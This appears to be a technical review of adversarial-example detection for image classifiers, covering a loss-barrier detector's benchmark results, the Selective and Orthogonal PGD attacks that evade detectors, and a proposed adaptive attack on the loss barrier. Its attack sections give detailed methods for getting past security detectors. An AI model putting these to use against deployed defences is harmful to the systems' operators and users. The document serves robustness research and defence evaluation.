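On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is slightly below the common 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have no fixed budget because they search for the smallest change that works. All the attacks are oblivious because they targeted only VGG-16.

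### The baselines

Vrabel and colleagues compared their results with the scores Harder and colleagues published for five other detectors. All five learn from labelled examples of attacks, but they measure different things.

The first uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed mainly as a way to study adversarial examples. LID estimates how many dimensions the data around an input appear to have. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, while in three dimensions it takes in eight times as many. The estimate from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest natural examples is

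LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.4. Distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, because most neighbours in a high-dimensional space are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher values, since an attack can change an image in every pixel direction, while natural images vary in far fewer directions. The detector computes the estimate in each layer of the network and combines the values using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

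The Mahalanobis detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures how far an image's features f(x) lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how much they normally vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 is large in a direction where the features' standard deviation is 0.5, but small where it is 4. This detector, too, combines scores from several layers.

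The other three are the Fourier detectors that Harder and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). InputMFS uses the magnitudes from the input image, so it doesn't need the network. LayerMFS uses the magnitudes from the network's feature maps, and LayerPFS uses their phases.

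### Results

Each cell gives accuracy and then AUC, both in percent, so an AUC of 98.3 corresponds to 0.983.

| CIFAR-10 | LID | Mahalanobis | InputMFS | LayerMFS | LayerPFS | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4 / 90.8 | 95.6 / 98.8 | 98.1 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 100 | 97.0 / 99.9 | 69.8 / 76.8 |
| BIM | 85.6 / 93.3 | 97.3 / 99.3 | 93.5 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 100 | 98.0 / 99.9 | 95.2 / 98.6 |
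| PGD | 80.4 / 90.0 | 96.0 / 98.6 | 93.6 / 97.9 | 98.3 / 99.9 | 96.9 / 99.6 | 91.8 / 97.4 |
| DeepFool | 78.9 / 86.6 | 76.1 / 84.6 | 58.0 / 60.6 | 72.0 / 80.3 | 86.1 / 92.2 | 91.4 / 96.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.1 / 85.3 | 76.9 / 84.6 | 54.7 / 56.1 | 69.9 / 77.7 | 86.8 / 93.3 | 93.7 / 98.3 |

| CIFAR-100 | LID | Mahalanobis | InputMFS | LayerMFS | LayerPFS | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
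| FGSM | 72.9 / 81.1 | 90.5 / 96.3 | 95.5 / 98.4 | 99.5 / 100 | 96.9 / 99.3 | 67.3 / 72.8 |
| BIM | 76.5 / 85.0 | 73.5 / 81.3 | 89.1 / 94.1 | 97.1 / 99.5 | 90.3 / 96.7 | 84.3 / 92.5 |
| PGD | 79.0 / 86.9 | 76.3 / 82.1 | 90.9 / 95.1 | 97.0 / 99.7 | 92.6 / 97.6 | 88.9 / 95.2 |
| DeepFool | 58.9 / 64.4 | 89.2 / 95.3 | 58.8 / 62.2 | 83.8 / 91.0 | 78.8 / 84.4 | 86.8 / 94.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.8 / 67.2 | 89.0 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 54.6 | 87.1 / 93.0 | 79.1 / 84.0 | 92.9 / 97.3 |

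(The InputMFS values for FGSM on CIFAR-100 follow the detailed results of Harder and colleagues. Their comparison table, which Vrabel and colleagues copied, has the two numbers in reverse order.)

The loss-barrier detector does best against Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, it makes errors on 6.3% of the images, about half the 13.2% error rate of LayerPFS, the best baseline. It also beats the baselines on DeepFool for CIFAR-10 and on Carlini-Wagner for CIFAR-100. Vrabel and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the baselines on these two more advanced attacks, but the Mahalanobis detector is more accurate on DeepFool for CIFAR-100, at 89.2% against 86.8%.

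Against FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack, the loss-barrier detector performs worst of the six detectors on both datasets, while LayerMFS is almost perfect. Against BIM and PGD, the loss-barrier detector does better than LID but worse than LayerMFS and LayerPFS on both datasets.

The comparison puts the loss-barrier detector at a disadvantage in one respect, because Vrabel and colleagues tuned a single nearest-neighbour classifier jointly for all five attacks, whereas Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, Harder and colleagues also changed the layers and the type of classifier.

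However, the baselines may perform worse in this benchmark than they can. Lee and colleagues reported that their Mahalanobis detector, tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images while accepting 95% of natural ones. On a balanced test set, that is an accuracy of about 95%, compared with 76.9% in the VGG-16 benchmark. The network, attack settings and tuning all differ, so a lead of a few points in this benchmark may not hold elsewhere.

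The table also leaves out newer detectors. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) improved on LID by keeping the k logarithms in its formula as separate features instead of averaging them, and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They reported almost perfect detection of the same five attack types, and of AutoAttack, on networks including VGG-16 for both CIFAR datasets. They used their own samples and a budget of 8/255 for the norm-limited attacks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the loss-barrier detector was the best available in 2025, even against oblivious attacks.

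### Why does it miss FGSM?

Vrabel and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each attack optimises. FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the loss for the true class without aiming at any particular wrong class. They argue that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also lower the loss for one specific wrong class, which leaves a more distinct barrier on the path to that class's template.

This explanation fits FGSM, but it also predicts low scores for BIM and PGD. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector's accuracy is 95.2% on BIM, the highest of all five attacks, and 91.8% on PGD, slightly above DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, the detector is also more accurate on PGD than on DeepFool. It looks weak on BIM and PGD only when compared with the baselines, which score higher on both.

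The number of steps may matter more. The gradient of the loss for the true class y is

∇L(x, y) = Σₖ pₖ · ∇(zₖ − z_y)

where pₖ is the probability of class k and zₖ its logit. Each wrong class affects the gradient in proportion to its current probability. Once one wrong class has most of the probability, nearly the whole gradient serves to raise that class's logit relative to the true one. An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step, as BIM and PGD do, thus ends up pushing towards a single wrong class without having chosen it in advance. FGSM takes one large step using the gradient at the original image, so it can't reinforce whichever wrong class comes out ahead. This would explain why FGSM alone scores badly. Vrabel and colleagues did not publish barrier heights for each attack, so it remains a hypothesis.

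The high scores on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner may be partly due to the network's low confidence in the images these attacks produce, rather than to the barrier. DeepFool stops just after the predicted class changes, and Harder and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with its confidence setting κ at 0, so it too looks for an image that is only just misclassified. At the boundary between two classes, the top two logits are equal, so neither class can have a probability above 50%, and the suspect's loss for its predicted class is about 0.69 or higher. A network is usually much more confident about a natural image it classifies correctly, so the loss is lower. The last point on the loss curve is the suspect's own loss, and the nearest-neighbour classifier could recognise many of these images from that point alone. Removing the logits doesn't rule this out, because the last point remains.

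Another result from Harder and colleagues is consistent with this. They tested how well the Fourier magnitudes of different layers reveal attacks on CIFAR-10. Using only the image and the first layer, the AUC was already 97.5% for BIM but only 62.1% for DeepFool. For DeepFool it rose to 94.8% in the last layers, which suggests that this attack leaves its clearest traces near the network's output. Vrabel and colleagues report no comparison with a detector that uses only the suspect's own loss, which would show how much the rest of the curve adds.

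Another test would be to raise κ. If the winning logit leads every other by at least 10, the loss in a ten-class problem is below 0.0005, and the last point no longer looks unusual. The barrier might remain high or even grow, in which case the detector would still work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, ran oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, and the share that LID detected fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 40% at κ = 40. They had trained the detector on the same attack with the same κ each time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also found that LID misses high-confidence adversarial examples from an attacker who ignores the detector. A good score on Carlini-Wagner at the default κ may therefore not carry over to higher κ.

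### Untested conditions

Vrabel and colleagues tuned the detector on the same five attacks they tested it on, and a real attacker may use a different one. Harder and colleagues showed that the choice of training attack can greatly affect the baseline detectors. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 98.8% on FGSM when they trained it on FGSM, but only 20.0% when they trained it on BIM. LayerMFS fell from 80.3% to 33.1% on DeepFool when they trained it on Carlini-Wagner instead. Both lower values are worse than chance. Other combinations transferred well, including LayerPFS between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The loss-barrier detector has not been tested in this way.

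The benchmark also contains only natural images that the network classifies correctly. VGG-16 misclassifies about one in six CIFAR-10 images and more than one in four CIFAR-100 images. If it mistakes an ordinary photograph of a ship for an aeroplane, the detector blends the photograph with the aeroplane template, and the loss for "aeroplane" may well rise during the blending. The detector would then reject the photograph as an attack. Rejecting misclassified images could be useful, but these rejections add to the false positive rate, and the published scores don't include them.

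Accuracy and AUC also don't specify the false positive rate. On a balanced test set, the 93.7% accuracy for Carlini-Wagner could mean that the detector flags 2% of natural images and catches 89.4% of attacks, or flags 10% and catches 97.4%. This difference matters in practice because most inputs to a real service are natural. Vrabel and colleagues don't report a detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

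They did not study the choice of template either. Every decision for a class depends on one template photograph, and the barrier between two natural images varies widely from pair to pair. A template with an unusual background or viewpoint might produce high barriers to many ordinary images of its class. Comparing each suspect image with several templates might help, but it would require more runs of the network.

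The detection results all come from images of 32 × 32 pixels. The ImageNet barrier statistics come from larger images, but also from a different network and attack, and Vrabel and colleagues did not run the detector on ImageNet. In heavily regularised vision transformers, natural images do not reach the low-loss threshold for a mode, so even the best template would be worse than in other networks. The detector could still compute loss curves, but nobody has measured whether natural and adversarial curves differ enough for detection in these networks.

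The detector has been tested only against oblivious attacks. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could defeat it, as with most defences, but they left that test to future work because the current version of the detector is not differentiable. Its nearest-neighbour vote stays constant while the image changes slightly and then jumps when a neighbour changes, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. The losses on the curve do have gradients, because they come from the network itself. Athalye and colleagues also showed in 2018 that attackers can get past a non-differentiable step by substituting a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. The vote therefore makes an adaptive attack less convenient to write, but does not show that one would fail.

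## How do projected gradient attacks fool a classifier and a detector at once?

A white-box attacker who faces a detector needs one image x′ that satisfies

f(x′) = t,  g(x′) ≤ φ  and  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget is easy to enforce because the images it permits form a simple shape, a cube for the maximum norm and a ball for the Euclidean norm. PGD can therefore move the image back inside that shape after each step.

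The images that pass the detector don't form a simple shape that an attack could project onto. Bryniarski and colleagues say this is why detectors are harder to evaluate than ordinary classifiers. The attack has to lower both the classifier's loss for the target class and the detector's score at the same time.

### The weighted sum

Attackers have usually combined the two quantities and minimised

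L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

over the images within the budget. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the classifier's loss. It plays the same role as the constant c in the Carlini-Wagner attack, so this method brings back the tuning that PGD had made unnecessary.

Suppose there are ten classes, the detector's threshold is 0, and the budget permits these three images (the numbers are invented):

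| Image | Loss for the target class | Detector score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.1 | Fools both |
| B | 2.5 | −4 | Passes the detector, but the classifier doesn't predict the target |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | Fools the classifier, but the detector flags it |

With λ = 1, the sums for A, B and C are 0.2, −1.5 and 2.001, so B has the lowest. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.29, 2.1 and 0.201, so C has the lowest. A has the lowest sum only if λ is between about 0.14 and 0.56, and the attacker doesn't know this range in advance. In some cases, no λ works. For example, if C had a score of 0.2, which is still above the threshold, A would have a lower sum than C only if λ were about 1 or more, and a lower sum than B only if λ were less than about 0.56.

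Images B and C are examples of what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste, in which an attack goes far beyond what one condition requires but fails to meet the other. B's detector score is −4, although any score up to 0 would pass. The attack could have used some of the pixel changes that lowered the score to help fool the classifier instead. The classifier gives C's target class a probability of 99.9%, far more than a misclassification requires, but the detector catches the image.

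The right λ can also change during the search. For example, in a two-pixel image, the gradient of the classifier's loss might be (3, 1) and the gradient of the detector's score might be (−2, 1). The weighted sum then has the gradient d = (3, 1) + λ · (−2, 1), and the attack moves the image a small distance in the opposite direction. The classifier's loss falls at a rate of d · (3, 1) = 10 − 5λ, and the detector's score falls at a rate of d · (−2, 1) = 5λ − 5. Both fall only if λ is between 1 and 2.

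If the detector's gradient shrinks to (−0.2, 0.1) a few steps later, the range moves to between 10 and 20, and no fixed λ lowers both quantities at both points. Bryniarski and colleagues argue more generally that a weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does. Also, if one gradient is much longer than the other, it determines nearly the whole step.

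### Selective PGD

The first remedy removes the weight. At each step the attack checks which class the network predicts, and follows only one of the two gradients:

d = ∇L(x′, t)  if f(x′) ≠ t
d = ∇g(x′)  if f(x′) = t

The new image is Π(x′ − α · d), where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the budget. In the 2022 conference version, Bryniarski and colleagues call this Selective Projected Gradient Descent (Selective PGD).

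The search starts from a natural image, which the classifier labels correctly and the detector probably accepts. The first steps therefore lower the loss for the target class. Once the network predicts the target, the next steps adjust the detector's score. If one of them undoes the misclassification, the following step lowers the target-class loss again. The attack never uses its budget to make the network more confident than necessary, as in image C, or to change the detector's score while the classifier is still right, as in image B. It also never adds the two gradients, so their relative lengths don't matter.

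When an attack alternates between classifier and detector steps, the steps can cancel each other. With the gradients from the two-pixel example and a step size of 0.1, a classifier step moves the image by (−0.3, −0.1). The loss falls by about 1.0, but the detector's score rises by 0.5. A detector step then moves the image by (0.2, −0.1), which lowers the score by 0.5 but raises the loss by 0.5. After both steps, the loss is 0.5 lower and the score is unchanged. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, in which case the steps undo almost all of each other's progress.

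### Orthogonal PGD

The second remedy also works on one condition at a time, but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other:

d = ∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) · ∇g  if f(x′) ≠ t
d = ∇g − (∇g · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²) · ∇L  if f(x′) = t

In the example, ∇L · ∇g = 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5 and ‖∇g‖² = 5. The first line therefore gives

d = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

This direction is orthogonal to the detector's gradient, because (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0. A step of size 0.1 moves the image by (−0.1, −0.2), which lowers the loss by 0.5 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. Selective PGD needed two steps to reach the same point. Once the classifier predicts the target, the second line gives d = (−0.5, 1.5), and a step then lowers the score without changing the loss.

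(The preprint writes the projection differently. Read in the usual way, its formula would give (4.5, 1.5), which is only a longer version of the classifier's gradient. The accompanying text states that the step is orthogonal to the detector's gradient, and the formula above follows the text.)

Orthogonal PGD in effect works out a suitable weight for the weighted sum from the gradients at every step, so the attacker doesn't have to find one by trial and error. The direction (1, 2) is the weighted sum's gradient for λ = 1, and (−0.5, 1.5) is half of its gradient for λ = 2. Both quantities decrease when λ is between 1 and 2.

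The other quantity stays only approximately constant, because gradients describe small changes and each step has a finite size. Projection into the budget can also change the step's direction, as can the sign function in the usual maximum-norm PGD step. For example, the signs of (1, 2) are (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) would raise the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues use the gradient itself in their update instead of its signs.

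Removing the overlap between the gradients also hurts the attack when they point in similar directions. If the detector's gradient were (2, 1), a plain step along the classifier's gradient would lower both quantities. A step along the orthogonal direction, (0.2, −0.4), with the same step size α would lower the loss only a fiftieth as much.

### Results against four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues measure success by SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that fool the classifier and evade the detector when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attacked image gets the target label and the detector flags 6% of them, or that only 94% get the target label and the detector flags none. SR@50 is much more demanding because the threshold is the median score of natural images, so an attacked image passes only if the detector scores it as less suspicious than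 half of them.

They attacked four detectors that no one had previously broken, all from leading security or machine learning conferences:

- The Honeypot defence records the average internal activity that its planted patterns, such as sets of 3 × 3 squares, cause in the network. It flags an image whose activity points in a similar direction to this record, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
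- Dense Layer Analysis records activity in the network's dense layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. A second network, trained on the activity that natural and attacked images cause, decides whether a new image is adversarial.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector gives the image to a second classifier that begins with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail. It compares the two classifiers' predictions, on the assumption that adversarial images lie near strongly curved decision boundaries and change class when the boundary shifts.
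- The SPAM detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It measures how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, because an attack disturbs the usual dependence between pixels.

Each attack targeted a wrong class chosen at random. The tests used CIFAR-10 for the first three detectors and ImageNet for SPAM, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.031 (8/255) in the maximum norm. The third column below gives the attack success rate from the detector's original paper, where it reported one for that budget.

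| Detector | Budget | Original paper | Selective, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.01 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Honeypot | 0.031 | – | 99.6% | 100% | 62.8% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.01 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.01 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
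| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 88.6% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 0.01 | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |
| SPAM | 0.031 | 3% | – | 100% | – | 62% |

Every detector failed almost completely at the larger budget, with a false positive rate of 5%. The detectors gave some protection at the smaller budget. Dense Layer Analysis gave the most, with the better attack still failing on 17% of images.

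The attacks also ran quickly, taking a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet with a single graphics processor. For the first three detectors, Bryniarski and colleagues used code and trained models from the original teams. The Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis teams confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors. This check was useful for Honeypot because its model had been converted to different software, and a conversion error could have made the attack look stronger than it was.

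The preprint gives inconsistent success rates for attacks on Honeypot at a false positive rate of 50%. It reports a rate above 99.9% in the text, but 93% and 92%, the figures shown here, in the table. The higher figure matches the table only at a false positive rate of 5%. The defence fails either way, because at a success rate of 93% the detector flags at most 7% of the attacked images while rejecting half of the natural ones.

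Against Honeypot, the attack drove the detector's score below that of a typical photograph. Against SPAM, Bryniarski and colleagues found it difficult to get the score below that of the original image, so the attacked images scored about the same as natural ones, with an AUC of almost exactly 0.5. SR@50 was only 54% and 62% because, when both groups have the same spread of scores, a threshold that rejects half of the natural images also rejects about half of the attacked ones.

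Neither attack is always better. Orthogonal PGD did better against Honeypot and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, especially at the stricter threshold. But against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, Selective PGD succeeded on 83% of images and Orthogonal PGD on only 37.4%. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain this reversal. The classifier's and detector's gradients may often agree here, since the detector reads the classifier's own layers, and Orthogonal PGD would then remove the part of each step that helps against both. Measuring the angle between the two gradients during the attack would test this. An evaluator can run both attacks on each image and count the defence as broken if either succeeds. Bryniarski and colleagues ran only Orthogonal PGD against SPAM because that detector processes just one image per second.

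### Detectors without useful gradients

Both attacks need the gradient of the detector's score, and some detectors don't provide one. Rounding and the loss-barrier detector's nearest-neighbour vote, for example, both cause this problem because a small change to the input usually doesn't change their output. The attacker can instead compute the gradient from a smooth substitute, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. An inaccurate substitute can make the search slower or less successful, but it can't make a failed attack look successful, because the finished image is still tested on the real detector.

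Such obstacles have often given a false impression of security. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that were proposed as secure in the white-box setting but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

SPAM has two steps of this kind, and the first is counting. For each pixel, SPAM takes the difference from the next pixel along a row, column or diagonal. It estimates how often a difference of x follows a difference of y, where x and y are whole numbers from −3 to 3. In a smooth-looking area, many small differences follow other small differences, and adversarial noise changes these frequencies. But a count changes only in jumps, when a difference moves from one whole number to another.

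Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with a sum. They selected the pairs that belong in a given cell of the table, added up the second differences in those pairs, and divided the total by x. Suppose three pairs belong in the cell for "1 followed by 2". Their second differences add up to 6, and dividing by 2 gives the correct count of 3. If a pixel changes slightly and one of the differences becomes 2.1, the true count stays at 3 but the substitute rises to 3.05, so it has a gradient. The approximation is crude. When the difference reaches 3, the pair leaves the cell and the count falls to 2, which is the opposite of what the gradient indicated. (The formula also needs a special case for x = 0, where it would divide by zero.)

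The second obstacle is that the original detector makes its final decision by passing the SPAM frequencies to an ensemble of many simple linear classifiers, which also gives no useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to make the decision from the same frequencies. With both substitutes, they could compute gradients from the detector's score back to the pixels, and they used those gradients to attack the original, non-differentiable detector.

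The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, so rough gradients can be enough. This result is stronger evidence against SPAM frequencies as a signal than against the published system, because the attackers replaced the ensemble with the neural network. They argue that the ensemble is not fundamental to the proposal. They also left out a second, more complex set of pixel statistics from the same paper, arguing that it follows the same principle and performs only slightly better.

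### When the attacks fail

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, applied both attacks to simpler detectors, which were ordinary image networks trained to label an image as natural or adversarial. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) and 50 classes of ImageNet. They used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and counted any wrong class as a success.

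Every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against plain PGD, the attack it was trained on. Under Orthogonal PGD, the AUC was 0.00 in 15 of the 18 combinations of design and dataset, which means the detector gave practically every natural image a higher adversarial score than every attacked one. The detector's owner could also flag unusually low scores, but an attacker who knew this could stop at an ordinary score. The main exception was a VGG-16 detector on CIFAR-10, which kept an AUC of 0.61 and an SR@5 of 37%. Lapid and colleagues don't establish why this detector did better.

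Lapid and colleagues then continued to train the detectors on images from Orthogonal PGD, generating new attacks as the detector changed. Afterwards, neither attack had an SR@5 above 6% in any combination. The detector's loss, which the attack had previously driven to zero within a few steps, now levelled off orders of magnitude higher. They interpret this as resistance, but it could also mean that the retrained detectors' gradients keep these two attacks from finding adversarial images that still exist within the budget.

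One of their results makes the second reading plausible. The attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, and some smaller budgets allowed success rates of up to 17%. A larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does, so an attack that always found the best image would do at least as well with the larger budget. The attacks must therefore have missed adversarial images that exist. How many they missed is unknown, and the retrained detectors may still be considerably harder to fool than the originals.

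Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their attack without understanding why they designed it as they did. Orthogonal and Selective PGD avoid perturbation waste on the four detectors in their study, but a future defence may call for one of the other ways to avoid it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), after studying thirteen published defences. The researchers who created these defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, and no single strategy would have worked for every one.

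Detection papers from 2026 include attacks on the detector, but they differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each detector it compares by optimising against that detector's own score. This is more informative than reusing one set of adversarial images, since one detector may easily catch images that evade another.

*GeoDetect* (2026) proposes a detector for models that process images and text together, and tests it against both selective-gradient and weighted-sum attacks. The detector scores an image by its position relative to a batch of natural reference images. In the weighted-sum test, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and how the owner calibrates it, but optimises against a different reference batch from the detector's. A full white-box attacker would have the detector's own batch and could optimise against the exact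 score.

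## Can an attacker remove the loss barrier?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the loss-barrier detector, and Vrabel and colleagues left that test to future work. Any answer must therefore be inferred from the detector's mathematics and from experiments on related systems, which suggest that the barrier offers limited protection. An attacker can use the loss curve's gradients, and attackers have defeated another defence that, like this detector, blends its input with natural images. A 2023 algorithm produces misclassified images that have almost no barrier on average, although they usually differ from ordinary photographs by more than the common perturbation budget allows.

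Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in 2017 and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic. The loss barrier may likewise appear only because existing attacks never try to avoid it.

### The gradient of the loss curve

Let a be the template, x the suspect image and t the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. The loss at a blend with weight α on the suspect is

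ℓ(α) = L((1 − α) · a + α · x, t)

If the attacker changes x slightly, the blend changes by α times as much. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is

∇ₓ ℓ(α) = α · ∇L(x(α), t)

The gradient on the right is the network's ordinary gradient, computed at the blend x(α). Every point on the loss curve except the template therefore gives the attacker a direction in which to change the suspect.

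The detector's other steps add little difficulty for an attacker. The template depends on the predicted class, which changes discontinuously, but a targeted attacker chooses that class in advance and so knows the template. Sorting the logits only rearranges them, so the attacker can still compute gradients through this step. The attacker needs a differentiable substitute only for the nearest-neighbour vote.

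One candidate is the squared distance between the suspect's loss curve and the curve of a stored natural image. In the invented example of the ship labelled "aeroplane", the suspect's curve was (0.0, 0.4, 3.1, 2.2, 0.1) and the natural aeroplane's was (0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). Writing v for the natural curve, the gradient of the squared distance is

Σᵢ 2(ℓᵢ − vᵢ) · αᵢ · ∇L(x(αᵢ), t)

The five network gradients, taken at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, get weights of 0, 0.15, 2.6, 2.85 and 0. A step against their weighted sum mainly lowers the loss at α = 0.5 and 0.75, the points that form the barrier. The attacker can use the distance as the detector's score in Selective or Orthogonal PGD, then check the finished image against the real vote.

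The last point on the curve is the classifier's own loss for class t, so an attack that lowers the whole curve also helps fool the classifier. Evading the detector and fooling the classifier may conflict less here than they do with other detectors, but nobody has measured the angle between the gradients of the two objectives.

The attacker can also target whichever class is easiest. On CIFAR-10 there are nine wrong classes, each with its own template, and one success is enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that had a separate detector for each class by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy fell to 11%, compared with 30% under the original team's adaptive attack. A better loss function contributed to the drop.

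Computing gradients at 250 blends would take about 250 times as much computation per step as ordinary PGD, but a few blends may be enough. One of Kim and colleagues' algorithms adjusts a whole curve of perturbations using the loss at only three points. Their curves don't end at a template, so this shows only that such an optimisation is practical.

### A smaller budget along the path

If the attacker changes the suspect by δ, the blend changes by αδ, so a budget of ε on the suspect becomes αε on the blend. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel value in the blend by up to 6/255 at α = 0.75, 4/255 at the midpoint and 2/255 at α = 0.25. Near the template the attacker can barely change the blend, but rarely needs to, because the network is usually confident there.

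The attacker also has only one δ for the entire path, so a change that lowers the loss at the midpoint may raise it at the suspect or create a new peak elsewhere.

This makes the task harder, but a small change per pixel can still have a large total effect. To first order, the attacker can lower the loss at a blend by at most αε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Lowering a peak at the midpoint from 5.99 to 1.79, the median heights for adversarial and natural pairs, would require that sum to be about 268. This is an average of only 0.0018 for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, but 0.087 per value for a CIFAR-10 image. The estimate is rough because the gradient changes as the attacker alters the image, and Vrabel and colleagues did not report its size at the barrier.

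Their bypass procedure provides some more direct evidence. It turned B, the highest-loss blend of two natural images, into a low-loss image B′ by changing pixels by at most 1% to 5% of the largest pixel value. Suppose B lies halfway between the template A and the suspect C. If the attacker replaces C with C + 2(B′ − B), the midpoint of the new straight path from A is B′. The first half of that path is the low-loss segment from A to B′ that Vrabel and colleagues already found.

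The change to the suspect is twice the change to B, so it is 2% to 10% of the largest pixel value. Some of these changes would fit within a budget of 8/255, which is 3.1% of the full range. But they come from natural pairs, which already have low barriers. For the altered revolver, one round of the procedure left secondary barriers on both segments. The second half of the attacker's path also ends at a new image, which the network might no longer assign to class t. An attacker would therefore have to optimise several blends together, including the endpoint.

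### A broken defence that also blends images

The closest adaptive test concerns a defence that relies on the same shrinking of the perturbation. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) proposed blending each input with a series of natural images and averaging the network's outputs. They expected blending to weaken an attack by shrinking the perturbation and by applying it to a different image from the one the attacker fitted it to. They designed the method for networks trained on blended images, whose outputs should change roughly linearly from one image to another.

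One version of the defence closely resembles the loss-barrier detector. It blends the input with natural images of the predicted class and treats a fall in that class's probability as a sign of an attack. In the idealised analysis by Pang and colleagues, if the input has a weight of 0.6 in the blend, a natural input keeps a probability of 1, while an adversarial input gets 0.4 from the natural image plus whatever the scaled-down perturbation still adds. To evade detection, an adaptive attacker has to raise that addition to about 0.6.

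Tramèr and colleagues attacked the other version, which blends the input with images of classes the network did not predict. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a network that had already undergone adversarial training:

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Untargeted | 42.5% |
| Mixup Inference | Oblivious | 63.4% |
| Mixup Inference | Adaptive attack by Pang and colleagues | about 57% |
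| Mixup Inference | Adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% |

The first adaptive attack produced several perturbations separately and averaged them at the end. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at each of 50 PGD steps, which removed nearly all of the defense's benefit. They drew new natural images at every step and again for testing, so their perturbations did not depend on particular images.

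This shows that an attacker can optimise a perturbation to work after blending. The loss-barrier detector may still be harder to evade. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the predicted-class version, and they kept the input's weight at 0.6, whereas the loss curve includes blends where the attacker has much less influence. An attacker also only has to make the average output wrong to defeat Mixup Inference, while a single high peak on the loss curve might be enough for detection.

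### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. A level set consists of all the images to which a network gives the same probability for a stated class. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from an image of one class, such as a goose, and moves towards a picture of another, such as a Scottish terrier. Along the way it keeps the probability of "goose" high. In the ImageNet experiments, each iteration worked as follows:

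1. Subtract the current image from the terrier picture to get the remaining difference Δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for "goose" at the current image.
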